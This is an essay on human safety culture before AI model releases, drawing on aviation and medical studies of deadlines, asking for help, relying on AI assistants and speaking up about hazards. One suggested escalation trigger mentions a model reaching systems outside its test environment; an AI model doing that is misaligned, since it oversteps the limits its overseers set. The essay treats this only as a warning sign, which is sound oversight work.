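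The NTSB also found that 17 of the 31 accident flights with known timings (55%) were late. In a sample of ordinary flights, 17–28% left late and 21–35% arrived late. Even if 35% of ordinary flights were late, a late flight would have been about 2.3 times as likely as a punctual one to have such an accident ((0.55 / 0.45) / (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 2.3). This ratio is very rough because there were so few accidents. Hurry may not explain all of the difference, because bad weather can both delay a flight and endanger it, but weather was a factor in only seven of the 17 late flights.

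Inexperience may have contributed to the accidents. Of the 32 first officers whose length of service was known, 17 were in their first year in the job. But the captains were flying the aircraft in more than 80% of the accidents, and they were mostly veterans, half of them with at least 14,000 flying hours. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006) examined 19 more recent accidents, including that of Flight 1420. According to NASA's summary of the paper, almost any experienced pilot who knew only what these crews knew at the time could have made similar errors. The presence of a senior engineer therefore doesn't guarantee that a release team will change its plan.

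Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that accident records leave out flights on which crews took the same risk and landed safely. If pilots nearly always carry on in doubtful weather, most errors in accident reports will be decisions to carry on, even if doing so is rarely dangerous. The records show that plan continuation is common in accidents, but not how much it raises the chance of one.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a simple exercise called a *premortem*, which Klein devised. Before carrying out a plan, the team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then each person reads some out, starting with the leader. The exercise relies on the finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. It might also make it easier for a junior engineer to mention a doubt, because everyone has to produce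 one. Setting rules before anyone is trying to meet a launch date might also help.

### Deadlines in teams that value safety

*Safety climate* means the shared impression in a group of how much the group values safety and supports it in practice. Groups with a good safety climate usually have fewer accidents. But most of the evidence comes from workers who could be hurt themselves or who are close to the people they might hurt, so it is less clear whether a company's strong commitment to safety would protect its engineers from the effects of deadlines.

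In *Safety climate and increased risk*, a University of East Anglia study accepted for publication in 2015, Daniels, Beesley and colleagues recruited engineers who worked much further from the danger. The 165 engineers, in 42 teams, were designing offshore oil and gas platforms or industrial plants. Many of the engineers had never worked on such a site, and they had little or no contact with the people who would build or operate their designs. AI engineers are in a similar position, since they seldom meet anyone their model has harmed.

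The engineers first rated their team's safety climate on a five-point scale. Then, for two to four working weeks, a handheld computer questioned them four times a day, which produced about 5,750 sets of answers. It asked whether they were working to a strict deadline and whether, in the past hour, they had used any of four shortcuts:

- making assumptions about missing data
- reusing an old design without updating it
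- applying a solution that had worked before
- adding a feature that someone else would need to check

Engineers reported about 1.5 times as many shortcuts when they had a deadline (a regression coefficient of 0.42, and e^0.42 ≈ 1.5). Whether the deadline was imminent made no significant difference.

Deadlines had a larger effect on engineers who rated their team's safety climate highly (interaction coefficient 0.33). A deadline was associated with about 2.1 times as many shortcuts (e^0.75) among engineers who rated the climate one point above their team's average, but only about 1.1 times as many (e^0.09) among those who rated it one point below.

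Daniels and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished designs. A safety engineer rated the complexity of 31 teams' offshore designs without knowing the teams' deadlines or safety climate. Complex designs give more chances for something to go wrong. Among teams with a good safety climate, those with frequent deadlines tended to produce more complex designs. Among teams with a poor climate, deadlines were unrelated to complexity. The interaction between deadlines and climate explained a further 18% of the variation in complexity. But it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added a second, closely related interaction to the analysis, so this result is less secure than the one for shortcuts.

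Their explanation is that a busy engineer on a safety-minded team expects her colleagues to catch any problems, so she concentrates on meeting the deadline. In the invented monitoring example, the engineer might not look into the missing records because she assumes someone more careful will ask about them.

The study didn't measure what engineers expected of their colleagues, and other explanations are possible. Adding a feature for someone else to check may be sensible if teammates do check it, and reusing a proven solution can be safer than inventing a new one. The researchers also observed teams rather than assigning deadlines at random, so demanding projects could have caused both the deadlines and the shortcuts.

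The evidence that a good climate failed to protect engineers from the effects of deadlines is stronger than the evidence that it made their decisions riskier. In the study's graph, engineers who perceived a good climate used fewer shortcuts than others when they had no deadline, but more when they had one. However, the reported significance tests are for the effect of deadlines, not for the difference between good and poor climates with or without a deadline.

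Daniels and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be weaker when each person's safety work is visible and has its own clear standards. For an AI release, a team could write one name beside each check, so that an engineer short of time can't assume a colleague is doing it.

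## Asking for help when senior colleagues are scarce

An engineer assigned to a check still needs someone to consult when the result looks odd. Asking takes up a senior colleague's time as well as her own, and she may worry that it makes her look less capable. Some researchers therefore treat asking for help as a decision in which people weigh the likely drawbacks against the likely benefits. *With a grain of salt?* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020) describes this approach in work on trainee family doctors.

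Asking for help has been studied most in medical training. A junior doctor often sees the patient first, may not know what to do, and has to ask a senior doctor who also judges her progress. A junior engineer close to a release is in a similar position, with two differences. Teaching hospitals have to supervise their trainees, while an AI company largely decides how much supervision its engineers get. And a patient who is getting worse usually shows signs of it, while a faulty evaluation can look normal. Both differences probably make engineers less likely than doctors to ask for help, so the medical findings may understate the problem among engineers.

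### What junior doctors weigh up

For *Preserving professional credibility* (2009), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues spent 216 hours watching medical teams at three Canadian teaching hospitals. The 124 participants included 57 residents (qualified doctors training in a speciality) and 31 attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge). The researchers also held 36 long interviews, using filmed scenes to draw out reasons that people might not mention unprompted.

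When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees considered how serious the medical question was and whether it fell within their role. They also considered whether the supervisor was available and approachable, how much they wanted to be independent, and how the request would affect their evaluation. They believed that frequent or unnecessary requests damaged their credibility, so they protected it by building a case for why the question mattered, working out a plan before asking, choosing carefully whom to ask, and saving questions for a good moment.

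Bringing a plan along with a question helps everyone, since a senior can then answer faster. Saving questions for later is riskier before an AI release. If an engineer notices a fault on the first morning of a three-day test but doesn't mention it until the end, there may be no time to rerun it.

*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (Wiese, Kilty and Bennett, 2018) reviewed the wider literature on how trainee doctors learn from seniors during ordinary work. The review was a *realist synthesis*, which examines which circumstances trigger which responses, and with what results, instead of averaging the findings. The reviewers selected 90 of 5,197 papers, and only 17 of the 90 dealt with seeking support. Most of the 90 were interview or observation studies, so the review is better evidence of why trainees hold back from asking for help than of how often they do.

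Trainees asked for help more readily when seniors were approachable and had told them clearly when to call. Seniors discouraged them by showing impatience, mentioning how busy they were or complaining about earlier calls. This discouragement may matter only when it is unclear whether help is needed, but that is usually the case with the odd results that worry engineers before a release.

Trainees who fear that asking for help will damage their reputation are partly right. Wiese and colleagues report that seniors thought less of trainees who asked too often, and gave less independent work to those who actively requested help. Telling trainees that there are no stupid questions will therefore achieve little if their manager still counts questions against them when deciding whom to promote.

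People also ask for help differently when senior colleagues are busy. The 16 trainee family doctors whom Sturman and colleagues interviewed in Brisbane put off questions when they or their supervisors were short of time. Sometimes they settled for a quick phone call when they would have preferred the supervisor to see the patient. Some had waited up to 20 minutes for help, and several had gone ahead with a plan in the meantime, knowing they might have to "backpedal". The trainees also judged their supervisors, and one preferred whoever gave a quick opinion and was "always bloody right". If every junior engineer in a company has the same preference, a few trusted people will get most of the questions.

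For *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training* (2020), Sturman, Tapley and colleagues surveyed 778 trainees, 89% of those eligible. They cite earlier research in which trainees in their first six months sought help during 11% of consultations. In the survey, 19% thought asking for help lowered the patient's opinion of them, 25% thought it raised it, and the rest expected no change. Trainees who were new to their practice had almost four times the odds of expecting a worse opinion. The survey covered trainees' beliefs about patients, not supervisors' actual opinions, so it can't show how much asking for help harms a trainee's reputation. But it suggests that newcomers worry most about how asking makes them look, and the leading AI companies have many newcomers.

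Gilani, Gulbrandsen and colleagues shadowed 20 new doctors in Norwegian emergency departments and interviewed them afterwards (*First-year residents' experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*, 2026). Only the largest of the five hospitals had senior doctors reliably present around the clock, and even there they might be operating or asleep. The residents hesitated more at night and with seniors they had never met. Not knowing whether anyone would be available added to their uncertainty.

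Two of their stories show how much senior doctors' responses can vary. One resident was unsure about an X-ray, asked a senior doctor to look, and had an answer in what felt like two seconds. Another asked for help with putting a cast on a broken arm, received only a very brief instruction, and got it wrong. The orthopaedic surgeons laughed about it at the morning meeting.

People who fear a supervisor's judgement often ask someone else for help. Galema, Wietasch and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 junior doctors in the Netherlands for *Exploring Junior Residents' Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*. Graduates there typically work for about three and a half years before they get a place in specialist training, while senior doctors judge whether they deserve one. Many of the 29 worried about their careers and turned to nurses, other residents and friends.

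In an older model by Borgatti and Cross, based on other organisations, people are more likely to consult a colleague if they know what the colleague knows, value that knowledge and can reach the colleague in time. The downsides of asking made no significant difference in that research. The Dutch interviews suggest that they matter more when the person with the answer also has power over the asker's career. A junior engineer may likewise prefer to ask another junior, but two second-year engineers can easily agree that a result is fine because neither has seen the fault before.

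### When a question is worth asking

A simple model combines these costs. Let *p* be the chance that an odd result reflects a serious fault, and *L* the loss if nobody deals with it. Let *q* be the chance that a senior colleague, once asked, prevents the loss. Asking then saves *pqL* on average. It costs *c* in time and *r* in damage to the junior's reputation. Asking therefore pays when

p > (c + r) / (qL)

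As an invented example, suppose a question takes a quarter of a working day in total (*c* = 0.25), the senior prevents the loss 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6), and a serious fault does damage equivalent to 200 working days (*L* = 200). If asking doesn't harm her reputation, the junior should ask whenever the chance of a serious fault exceeds 0.25 / 120, or about 0.2%. If she would work five extra days to avoid looking foolish (*r* = 5), the threshold rises to 5.25 / 120, or about 4.4%.

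Between those two thresholds, the company would want to hear the question, but the junior has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the engineer's 400 missing records indicate a serious problem. Asking about them would save the company 2.4 days of work on average and take a quarter of a day. She doesn't ask, because the damage to her reputation would feel as bad to her as losing five days of work, though it would barely affect the company.

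The model assumes that the junior engineer gives full weight to the company's loss, but few employees do. If she counts only a tenth of it, her threshold rises to about 44% with reputational harm included and 2% without it. A conscientious engineer might instead count harm to the public that the company would never pay for, which would lower her threshold.

When seniors are scarce, *c* goes up and *q* goes down. A question might take up a whole day, because the junior has to wait and the senior has to drop work on another launch. If a hurried answer then prevents the loss only 30% of the time, the threshold is about 1.7%, even with no damage to anyone's reputation. Some of the reluctance to ask before a release is therefore reasonable.

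The model is more useful to a company deciding what to change than to an individual engineer, who won't do this calculation at work and, if new, can't tell a 0.1% chance from a 5% chance. The company can make senior colleagues easier to reach, give them time to answer properly, or make sure that asking a question doesn't harm the person who asks.

### What trials of closer supervision found

A company could also have seniors watch the work more closely, so that juniors need to ask for help less often. Researchers tested versions of this idea in two randomised trials at American hospitals, with disappointing results.

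*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports a nine-month trial with 22 attending physicians and 1,259 patients on a general ward. Each physician spent some weeks joining the junior doctors' rounds of patients already on the ward, and other weeks available but not on those rounds. Teams made 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with the attending physician on the round and 107.6 without, a 15% difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 11% increase, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

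The attending physician's presence had a clearer effect on the juniors. Teams spent the same time on these patients either way, but interns, who are in their first year, spoke for 55 minutes with the attending physician present and 64 minutes without. Among the more experienced residents, 58% felt autonomous when the attending physician joined them, compared with 97% when working without one. The attending physicians rated the quality of care more highly when they took part, so seniors may overestimate how much their presence helps.

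A senior who leads the discussion can easily settle on an explanation before the junior has mentioned the detail that contradicts it, though the interns' silence doesn't prove that they kept back anything important. In Physician's Weekly, Finn advised training programmes to fit supervision to their own residents' needs and not to assume that more is always better.

In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) tested whether a specialist should be in the building at night. For a year at a Philadelphia hospital, they randomly chose the weeks when an intensive care specialist would work in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, residents ran the unit at night and could phone the daytime specialists at home.

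Among 1,598 patients, the specialist's presence did not significantly change how long they stayed in intensive care. Death rates there were also similar, at 19% with the specialist in the unit and 18% without. Kerlin and colleagues had expected more benefit for the sickest patients and in the months when the residents were newest, but found none in either case. Most of the 41 residents who answered a survey said the night-time specialist improved care and supported them.

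The residents in the comparison group still had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour, in person or by phone. Kerlin took this as the main lesson. She told Fierce Healthcare, in *Patient outcomes unaffected by nighttime ICU docs*, that patients do just as well when residents and nurses can reach a senior doctor on call. Her paper offers other explanations. The unit already had strong daytime staffing, which left less room for improvement, and bringing in a different specialist at night may have disrupted some patients' care.

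An earlier study that Kerlin and colleagues cite compared 49 intensive care units. Units with a specialist at night had lower death rates among the 22 where specialists did not routinely treat patients during the day, but not among the 27 with strong daytime cover. The hospitals had chosen their own staffing, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it suggests that an extra senior colleague helps most where there are few. An engineer whose only experienced colleague is busy with another launch has less support than the residents in either trial.

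Close supervision can also do harm. In Wiese and colleagues' review, trainees under micromanaging seniors were frustrated and poorly prepared to work alone, while those with hands-off seniors felt overwhelmed and feared nobody would notice their limits. A junior who expects a senior to look at everything may also check less herself, much as the oil platform engineers may have relied on safety-minded teammates.

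The evidence is mixed. *Patient safety improvement in the gastroenterology department*, from a hospital in Tehran, reports that staff identified and prevented more errors when an active supervisor was present. But the hospital changed several practices during the project and had no randomised comparison, so the other changes may explain some of the improvement.

### Making it easier to ask

The comparison group in Kerlin's trial had a rule about when to call and a senior who would answer. Both are easy to copy. A *written trigger* is an event after which a junior must contact someone senior, whether or not she feels sure. Because the rule requires the call, colleagues can't infer anything about her ability from it, and the harm to her reputation in the model falls close to zero.

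For an AI evaluation, the triggers might be:

- the monitoring software has lost more than 5% of the records
- someone wants to rerun a failed test for a second time
- the model has reached any system outside the test environment
- someone proposes to loosen a safeguard in the week before release

Suppose such a list leads to 20 calls per release. With the same invented numbers as before, the calls take five working days, and each serious fault they bring to a senior's attention saves 120 days on average. The list saves as much time as it takes if, once in every 24 releases, it brings up a serious fault that the junior would otherwise have kept to herself.

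A list of triggers for calling a senior colleague covers only the problems somebody has foreseen, so it also needs a general entry, such as any odd result that a junior can't explain after an hour. The list has to stay short, or seniors may start to dismiss the calls as false alarms.

Juniors also don't know who is free, and a *named senior on call* solves that problem. The Norwegian residents struggled most when they couldn't predict whether help would come. The burden on the senior may be modest, since the specialists at home in Kerlin's trial received a median of two calls a night. But an AI company would have to take other work off that person for the shift so that they have time to help.

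The Norwegian and Dutch doctors also found it harder to approach seniors they didn't know. CMPA, a Canadian association that gives doctors legal advice, warns that supervision is harder to keep consistent when trainees work with many supervisors. So a company would do better to rotate the job among a few people juniors have already met, preferably ones who don't write their performance reviews.

Some juniors will still stay quiet. Wiese and colleagues report that even in supportive teams, some trainees found it difficult to interrupt busy colleagues. Seniors can spare them from having to interrupt by checking in first, for example at four o'clock each afternoon in the week before a release. "Which result are you least sure of?" is harder to brush off than "Is everything all right?", and the senior should hear the answer before offering her opinion. She can also check the work without asking,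 as senior doctors do when they read patients' notes and double-check a trainee's findings. For an evaluation, she might read ten randomly chosen test records.

Molloy (2019) suggests that seniors should also voice their own doubts, a practice called *intellectual candour*. A senior engineer might say that she once approved a test with half the logs missing, and explain how she found out. This is meant to encourage juniors to admit their own uncertainty. Seniors still need to keep some credibility, so candour probably works best from people whose competence nobody questions.

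The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Trainees say in interviews that clear rules and approachable seniors make them more likely to ask, but neither randomised trial compared teams with and without triggers. The remedies also deal mainly with asking questions, which is easier for a junior than telling a senior that their decision seems wrong.

### AI assistants in place of senior colleagues

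Engineers can now also ask an AI assistant for help at any hour. When Anthropic interviewed its staff in 2025, many said they now went to Claude first with questions they once took to colleagues. One employee sent 80–90% of questions to Claude. Another relied on teammates 80% less than before but called the remaining 20% crucial. About half said they worked with colleagues as much as before.

In the model's terms, an AI assistant nearly removes both burdens of asking for help. One employee liked not having to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. The senior engineer who regretted that juniors came with questions less often added that they now got better answers and learned faster. It is unclear whether juniors in general rely on Claude more than seniors do. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people for their years of experience, but the company's report doesn't compare answers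 by experience.

Models have improved greatly since those interviews. An assistant can probably now answer many technical questions better than a tired colleague with two minutes to spare. In the missing-records example, an assistant with access to the logs could compare the lengths of all 1,000 runs within minutes. But it couldn't postpone the release, and it might lack information that colleagues never wrote down, such as the fact that the same software failed on long runs before the last launch. Anthropic's staff described a similar "cold start problem", in which Claude lacked what they knew about their own team's code.

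An assistant's reassurance can also stop a junior from asking a person when she still should. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious fault at 6%. That is above the 4.4% threshold in the earlier example, so she would ask a senior colleague despite the harm to her reputation. But she first tries an assistant that flags 60% of serious faults and correctly reassures her about 90% of harmless results. If it reassures her, the chance of a serious fault falls to (0.06 × 0.4) / (0.06 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.9), or about 2.8%. That is below her threshold, so she doesn't ask, although the company would want to hear about anything above 0.2%.

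Senior colleagues who answer questions all week also learn which tests are causing trouble, and they lose that information when juniors ask an assistant instead. If five juniors each ask an assistant about the same strange log entry, nobody may realise that all five had seen it.

Juniors who rely on an assistant may also build their own skills more slowly. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Anthropic's account, participants had a 35-minute coding task and then a 25-minute quiz without AI. The assistant could write the correct code on request. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the developers with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster at the task.

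How participants used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24% on the quiz, while those who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86%. But these groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the experiment shows access to AI lowered scores on average, but the comparison between styles of use is only descriptive. The developers who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

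Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. But in a set of trials with 1,222 participants, help from AI harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The two results may be compatible, because the gains in the first trial came mainly from participants who had asked the assistant to explain ideas.

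People may not notice what they have failed to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants who had used AI went on to solve 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never used it. Their scores while using AI had made them look more skilled than they were. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI didn't necessarily cause the whole gap. But a manager who judges a junior engineer by AI-assisted work could likewise trust her to review an evaluation alone before she is ready.

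None of these experiments measured the judgement that a release most needs, such as recognising when a score is suspiciously high, which takes far longer to learn than a programming library. Anthropic's report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which engineers need coding skill to check Claude's work but may lose that skill, or never develop it, by leaving the coding to Claude. Some of its staff do some tasks without AI to stay in practice. One senior engineer thought that someone early in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. Shortly before a release, a junior engineer is more likely to ask for the answer than for the explanation.

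A company can keep most of the benefit by letting juniors consult an assistant first but requiring them to call a person whenever a written trigger applies, even if the assistant has found a harmless explanation. Bringing the assistant's analysis to the call saves the senior time, and the senior still learns that something odd happened.

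## Speaking up, and how those in charge respond

Telling a senior colleague that a decision looks unsafe is harder than asking her for help, because she may have made the decision. Researchers use the term *safety voice* for telling people of equal or higher rank about a hazard, *safety silence* for keeping such a concern private, and *safety listening* for how the person who hears the concern responds.

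Almost all the evidence on speaking up comes from healthcare and aviation. Krenz and Burtscher (2020), in *Investigating voice in action teams*, found 26 studies that measured voice in teams doing urgent, dangerous work, of which 22 were in healthcare, two in aviation and two in the military. Thirteen were surveys, twelve were simulations, and only one observed people in real work. Krenz and Burtscher also criticise the field for paying little attention to the listener.

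### What people weigh before they speak

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 26 studies of doctors and nurses. Staff spoke up only if they believed a patient was at risk, and people judge risk differently. In one study, doctors rated the possible harm in common situations lower than nurses did. Staff also spoke up more readily when the situation was clear. Odd test results are seldom clear, which makes it harder for a junior engineer to speak up about them.

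Someone who sees a risk has to guess how others will react if they raise it. Hospital staff kept quiet when they feared reprisals, conflict or looking incompetent, and also when they expected that nobody would do anything. Pressure also came from people who weren't their superiors. Some junior doctors relied so heavily on experienced nurses that they hesitated to refuse the nurses' requests, even when they strongly disagreed. A junior engineer may similarly avoid criticising a test that a helpful colleague built.

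The largest study in Krenz and Burtscher's review, *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at one European airline. They were asked how often they had spoken up about safety and why they had sometimes stayed silent. On average, they said they had kept quiet in about half of the cases. The blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017) reproduces the results for each role, on a scale from 0 (never spoke up) to 100 (always did).

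| Role | People | Average score | Most common reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87 | Fear of damaging relationships (53%) |
| First officer | 334 | 31 | Fear of damaging relationships (43%) |
| Purser (head of cabin crew) | 307 | 28 | Conflict between efficiency and safety (70%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58 | Fear of punishment (81%) |

First officers are probably the closest match to junior engineers, since they are skilled but answer to the captain. A third of them had thought speaking up would be futile, 29% had feared a negative label, and only 13% blamed their own lack of experience. How often people spoke up differed greatly by role, but not significantly by age, sex or length of service. This suggests that lack of authority keeps people quiet more than inexperience does. But inexperience may matter more in an AI company, because a first officer usually knows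 what a normal landing approach looks like, while a new engineer may not know what a normal test log looks like.

Pursers had the lowest score, although they outrank the flight attendants. They manage a team but answer to the captain. Among pursers, 41% mentioned time pressure, compared with 11% of first officers. A team lead at an AI company is in much the same position before a release. A junior engineer could therefore raise a concern properly, and her lead might still not pass it on because the lead doesn't want to be the one to tell the executives.

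These scores depend on people remembering when they stayed silent and being willing to admit it. They also come from one airline more than a decade ago. An American survey suggests that habits can change, at least in hospitals. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports that 32% of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators speak up when they see colleagues do something potentially harmful, up from 10% in 2005. One of the survey's two sponsors, Crucial Learning, sells training in difficult conversations, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

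### Hints in place of plain statements

Someone who sees a danger may hint at it instead of staying silent or warning clearly, hoping that the listener will work out the rest. Researchers call this *muted voice*. Before an Air New Zealand plane hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, the first officer asked where the mountain was in relation to the aircraft. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, interpret the question as a hint that he was worried about hitting it.

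The best-known case is the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. As one began its take-off, its flight engineer asked whether the other was clear of the runway. The captain asked him to repeat the question, and he did, but the take-off continued. Krenz and Burtscher note that people usually tell this story as a lesson about an engineer who wasn't assertive enough, and overlook the captain's part.

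People hint because a hint is easy to back away from. If the worry turns out to be unfounded, the speaker has only asked a question. But a busy listener may answer the question and miss the concern. In 2017, the crew of Air Canada Flight 759 were approaching San Francisco and had mistakenly lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. They told the controller that they could see lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they could land. He replied, correctly, that nobody else was on the runway. The crew accepted this, so both they and the controller believed the plane was lined up with the runway. A pilot on the taxiway then said over the radio, "Where's this guy going? He's on the taxiway!" The controller told Flight 759 to abort the landing.

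An engineer's equivalent of "we see some lights" might be a message asking whether the monitoring log is usually this short. A lead busy with another launch could truthfully answer that logs vary. In a plain statement, the engineer would give the number of missing records, explain why they might matter and say what she wants to happen next. This is more embarrassing if she is wrong, but much harder to misunderstand.

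Okuyama and colleagues describe how nurses made plain statements easier to deliver. When the problem wasn't urgent, some collected facts first, and some began by explaining that they wanted to help the colleague as well as the patient. Others took the concern to a nurse manager instead of the person responsible. An engineer two days from a release has time to spend an hour collecting facts, but probably not a week.

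### What a leader's manner does

People in charge can change how readily others speak up. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), in which 55 medical students assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them to speak up and discouraged the other 27. He later made a planned mistake. Of the encouraged students, 23 (82%) challenged him, compared with eight (30%) of the discouraged students.

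The difference is 52 percentage points, though with so few students the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 points. Even 30 would be large. The students had only just met the surgeon, so a short exchange was enough to affect whether they would stop him making a mistake.

The trial had no neutral group, so it can't show whether encouragement helped or discouragement hurt. Nobody was in real danger, and the students' careers didn't depend on that surgeon. A junior engineer who has worked for the same lead for a year will also judge him by his past behavior, so a friendly sentence at the start of a release week may influence her less than it did the students. The trial still supports the idea of *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that nobody will punish questions, doubts or admitted mistakes.

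Even among the encouraged students, five of 28 said nothing. When several people notice a fault, one may speak up even if another keeps quiet. Suppose three juniors notice the same fault and decide independently, with the same chances of speaking up as in the trial. At least one would speak up 99% of the time in the encouraging team (1 − 0.18³) and 66% of the time in the discouraging one (1 − 0.7³). In practice, they may not decide independently, because each may assume that another has already reported it.

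Speaking up also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Suppose juniors notice 60% of serious faults and raise half of those, and their lead deals with half of what they raise. The team then fixes only 15% of serious faults this way (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). If juniors raise 80% of what they notice, that increases to 24%. If the lead also deals with 80% of what they raise, it reaches 38%. A company that trains people to speak up without changing how managers respond gets only part of the benefit.

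### What 172 cockpit transcripts show

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines what people do when they may die within minutes, which surveys and simulations can't show. It uses transcripts of cockpit recordings and radio traffic from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. The analysis covers 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers.

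Research assistants marked every turn in which someone raised a possible danger. They then scored the response in the next three turns as 2 for immediate action, 1 for agreement, 0 for no response or −1 for disagreement. Noort and colleagues compared the assistants' work on two of the 172 transcripts to check that different people would mark the same turns. Agreement was good, but the sample was small.

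Crew members raised at least one concern in all but two of the aircraft accidents, and concerns made up 14% of the crew's turns on average. Many researchers had instead assumed that accidents happen because someone, usually a junior, says nothing.

Silence may still have been common. Earlier research cited by Noort and colleagues suggests that people voice about 44% of their safety concerns. If a crew had eight concerns and voiced each independently with a 44% chance, they would voice at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.56⁸). We can't tell from the transcripts how many concerns the crew kept to themselves.

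It also doesn't mean that speaking up is useless, because the sample contains only accidents. In an invented example, 1,000 flights meet the same hazard. Someone speaks up on 990 of them and 10% of those crash, while nobody speaks up on the other ten and 20% of those crash. Speaking up halves the risk, yet 99 of the 101 crashes (98%) include a warning. To measure how much speaking up helps, researchers would need recordings of flights that landed safely, and airlines tightly restrict access to those.

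#### How crews listened

The average response scored 0.89, a little short of plain agreement. In 82 of the accidents, every response was favourable. For example, the first officer of a Scandinavian Airlines flight kept reporting engine trouble after ice had entered the engines, and was listened to, but this didn't prevent the accident. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. Before a TWA flight hit a mountain in 1974, the first officer complained about the altimeter, saying "I hate the altitude jumping around". The captain changed the subject to another instrument.

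Crews who listened poorly also voiced fewer concerns, and this held when only junior members' concerns were counted (p = 0.026). Noort and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a bad response discourages the next warning. The link is weak, as listening quality accounts for only 4–5% of the variation in how much people spoke up. The analysis compares whole transcripts, so it can't show which came first. An overwhelming emergency might also make a crew both speak and listen less.

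Noort and colleagues report four other results whose p values don't match the other statistics given. A p value is the chance of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Each result comes from an F test, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. Readers can recalculate the p value from the F value and the two numbers in brackets beside it.

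| Reported result | Printed test | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews listened less to juniors | F(1, 229) = 1.345 | 0.002 | about 0.25 |
| Listening improved over the years | F(1, 133) = 1.685 | below 0.001 | about 0.20 |
| Poor listening went with more damage | F(1, 151) = 8.697 | below 0.001 | about 0.004 |
| Power distance predicted how much crews spoke up | F(3, 151) = 3.104 | below 0.001 | about 0.03 |

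The results for damage and power distance are weaker than printed but still pass the usual 5% threshold, while the other two do not. The error may be in the bracketed numbers, since F(229, 859) would fit both the printed p value and effect size for juniors, and roughly matches the 1,090 responses in the data. But that test would compare about 230 groups, not two ranks, so it might not show that rank made a difference. The claim that crews listened less to juniors is plausible, but this study is poor evidence for it.

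The link between poor listening and damage is also hard to interpret. Almost all the aircraft (97%) were badly damaged or destroyed, so there was little variation in damage to explain. A sudden catastrophe could also cause both the damage and the poor listening.

*Power distance* is how far people accept that nobody should challenge those of higher rank. Noort and colleagues had no measure of it for individual pilots, so they used a national score for the country where the airline was registered. A junior's odds of voicing a concern in any given turn were about 1.5 times lower when the score was 50 points higher, on a scale of roughly 100. Surprisingly, captains in high-scoring countries were no worse at listening to juniors. If that is right, juniors there may have held back because of what they expected rather than how their own captain behaved. However, a national score is a poor guide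 to any one team, and AI companies employ people from many countries.

Noort and colleagues expected concerns to make up a growing share of cockpit talk after airlines began teamwork training around 1981, but the share fell. They suggest that captains who listen better don't need to hear a warning twice. Part of the decline may also come from a change in recording equipment, which they don't discuss. Pandolfo and colleagues note that older recorders typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s onwards keep two hours. A longer recording contains more routine talk, so the same number of warnings makes up a smaller share. For example, ten warnings are 20% of 50 speaking turns but only 5% of 200.

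### Six ways to respond to a concern

By scoring disagreement at −1, below silence, Noort and colleagues treated every refusal as bad listening. Yet people who raise concerns are sometimes wrong. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, set out a better classification, known as EARS. They built it from 45 flight conversations, refined it on 40 more and tested it on another 110, including near misses as well as crashes. It sorts responses into six types:

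- *Implementing* means agreeing and acting. When a controller saw a Virgin Australia aircraft taking off from the wrong runway and told it to stop, the crew stopped.
- *Declining* means understanding the concern but disagreeing with it, or being unable to do what the speaker wants. A controller who had lost an aircraft on radar told its crew that he couldn't guide them to the runway.
- *Questioning* means checking what the speaker said or asking for more detail, such as how many people are on board.
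- *Elaborating* means adding information or discussing what to do. On a UPS cargo flight, one pilot smelled burning wood, another said he had smelled it too, and they worked out together where it was coming from.
- *Dismissing* means ignoring the concern, brushing it aside or attacking the speaker. When two crew members warned a captain that the aircraft was about to stall, he told them to back off. It stalled and crashed.
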